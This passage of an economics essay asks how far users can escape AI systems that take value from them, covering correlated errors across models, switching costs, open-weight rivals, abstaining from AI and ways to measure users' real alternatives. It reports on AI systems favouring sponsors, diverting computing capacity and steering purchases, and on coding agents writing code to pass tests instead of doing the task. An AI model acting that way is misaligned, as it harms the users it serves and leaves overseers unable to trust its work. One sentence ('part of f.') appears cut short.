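Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree only a third of the time. Models that shared a developer or a design had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed.

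*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) suggests that rival assistants might make similar choices because leading models learn from largely overlapping text, have similar designs and go through related alignment training. It cites early evidence that shopping agents concentrate their purchases on a few typical products, so a shopper who changed assistants might get the same recommendations as before.

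Suppose a fault in a woman's AI system costs her 20 a year and moving to a rival would cost her 50. With a discount factor of 0.9, switching to a rival certain not to have the fault would save her 180 in today's terms. If there is a 60% chance that the rival shares the fault, the expected saving is 72, and she should still move. At 80%, it falls to 36, and she should stay. Moving between similar systems is easier, because the same instructions and habits work on both, but she also gains less by moving.

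Wrong answers to test questions are only indirect evidence about extraction. Two models might share many factual errors but differ in whether they favour a sponsor or divert computing capacity, because those behaviours depend partly on each company's training and business. The two coding agents that Ma and colleagues tested differed in how often they wrote code to pass the tests instead of doing the task. But shared faults are a particular problem for the idea that biased advisers can protect a user when their biases offset one another.

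### Models that nobody can take back

A company that releases a model's weights can't withdraw the copies people have downloaded. Someone with enough computing power can run her own copy indefinitely, and the developer can't change its behaviour or add advertisements to it. Most users would have to rent access from a host, but hosts are easier to replace than developers. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open-weight models each sold by at least ten hosts.

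Open-weight models were about 90% cheaper than private models with similar test scores, yet their share of usage on OpenRouter fell from 45% in August 2025 to 25% in December. Either the tests don't measure something customers value, or customers have other reasons to avoid open-weight models, such as worries about privacy or support. For those customers, open-weight models are a weaker outside option than their price and test scores suggest.

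A cheap rival may still limit what people pay even if they don't switch to it. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a model in which a cheap open rival wins the customers who value AI least, while those who value it most stay with the premium product. The premium company does best by cutting its prices for the people in between, who then benefit from a rival they don't use. The rival gives the least protection to the customers who value AI most, although they have the most to lose.

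In late 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest public ones. This lag is part of f. If a woman can produce 100 with the best system and 90 with an open one, the best system can take 10 from her even if moving costs nothing. Copies that people have already downloaded won't get worse, but if developers stopped releasing new open models, the gap would grow every year. Running her own copy also doesn't protect her from faults the model acquired in training, which could include the ones she was trying to escape.

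### Doing without AI

If every system takes too much, people could stop using AI. Most American firms were still working without it recently. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure was between 50% and 60%. More than half of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer parts of the business, so many of them could probably have gone back to working without it.

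Going without AI becomes a worse option as competitors adopt it. Suppose a translator can earn 80 a year with an AI system and 50 without one, so the system can take up to 30 before she would do better without it. Then other translators begin using AI, and the price of a page halves. She now earns 25 without AI but can still earn 80 with it by translating more pages. The system can now take up to 55, although neither it nor the translator has changed. Each translator who adopts AI reduces what the others can earn without it, but has no reason to take that into account.

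Abstaining from AI therefore protects a firm in a competitive trade much less than it protects a person whose income doesn't depend on outcompeting AI users, such as someone who uses a chatbot for company or recipes. A profession might preserve the option of abstaining by agreeing to limit its use of AI, but each member would gain by breaking the agreement. This is one way gradual disempowerment could occur without anyone being forced to use AI.

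### How to measure the real outside option

The number of rival systems is a poor guide to what a user would get by leaving. Researchers could measure this by offering people randomly chosen sums to move all their work to another assistant for three months. The smallest sum that persuades someone to move would show how much she expects to lose by moving. People who went back once the payments stopped would mostly have had good reason to prefer their old assistant, while most of those who stayed with the new one would have been held back earlier by the one-off effort of switching or by wrong beliefs about the alternative.

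Researchers could give a random half of the participants tools for moving their files, memory and connections to other software, which would show how much easier such tools can make switching. They should also record what people produce and spend before and after the switch, because someone may be satisfied with an assistant that costs her money.

Auditors could test whether the alternatives differ by giving many systems the same shopping requests and paid tasks and recording what each one takes. The important figure is how often the best alternative takes just as much as the user's present system in the same case. If two systems each steer 20% of purchases, a user gains from comparing their recommendations only if they steer different purchases.

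Economists could separately track the earnings of firms that don't use AI, in industries where competitors adopt it at different speeds. If those earnings fell as adoption rose, the size of the drop would show how much more an AI system could take from a firm before the firm was better off refusing it.
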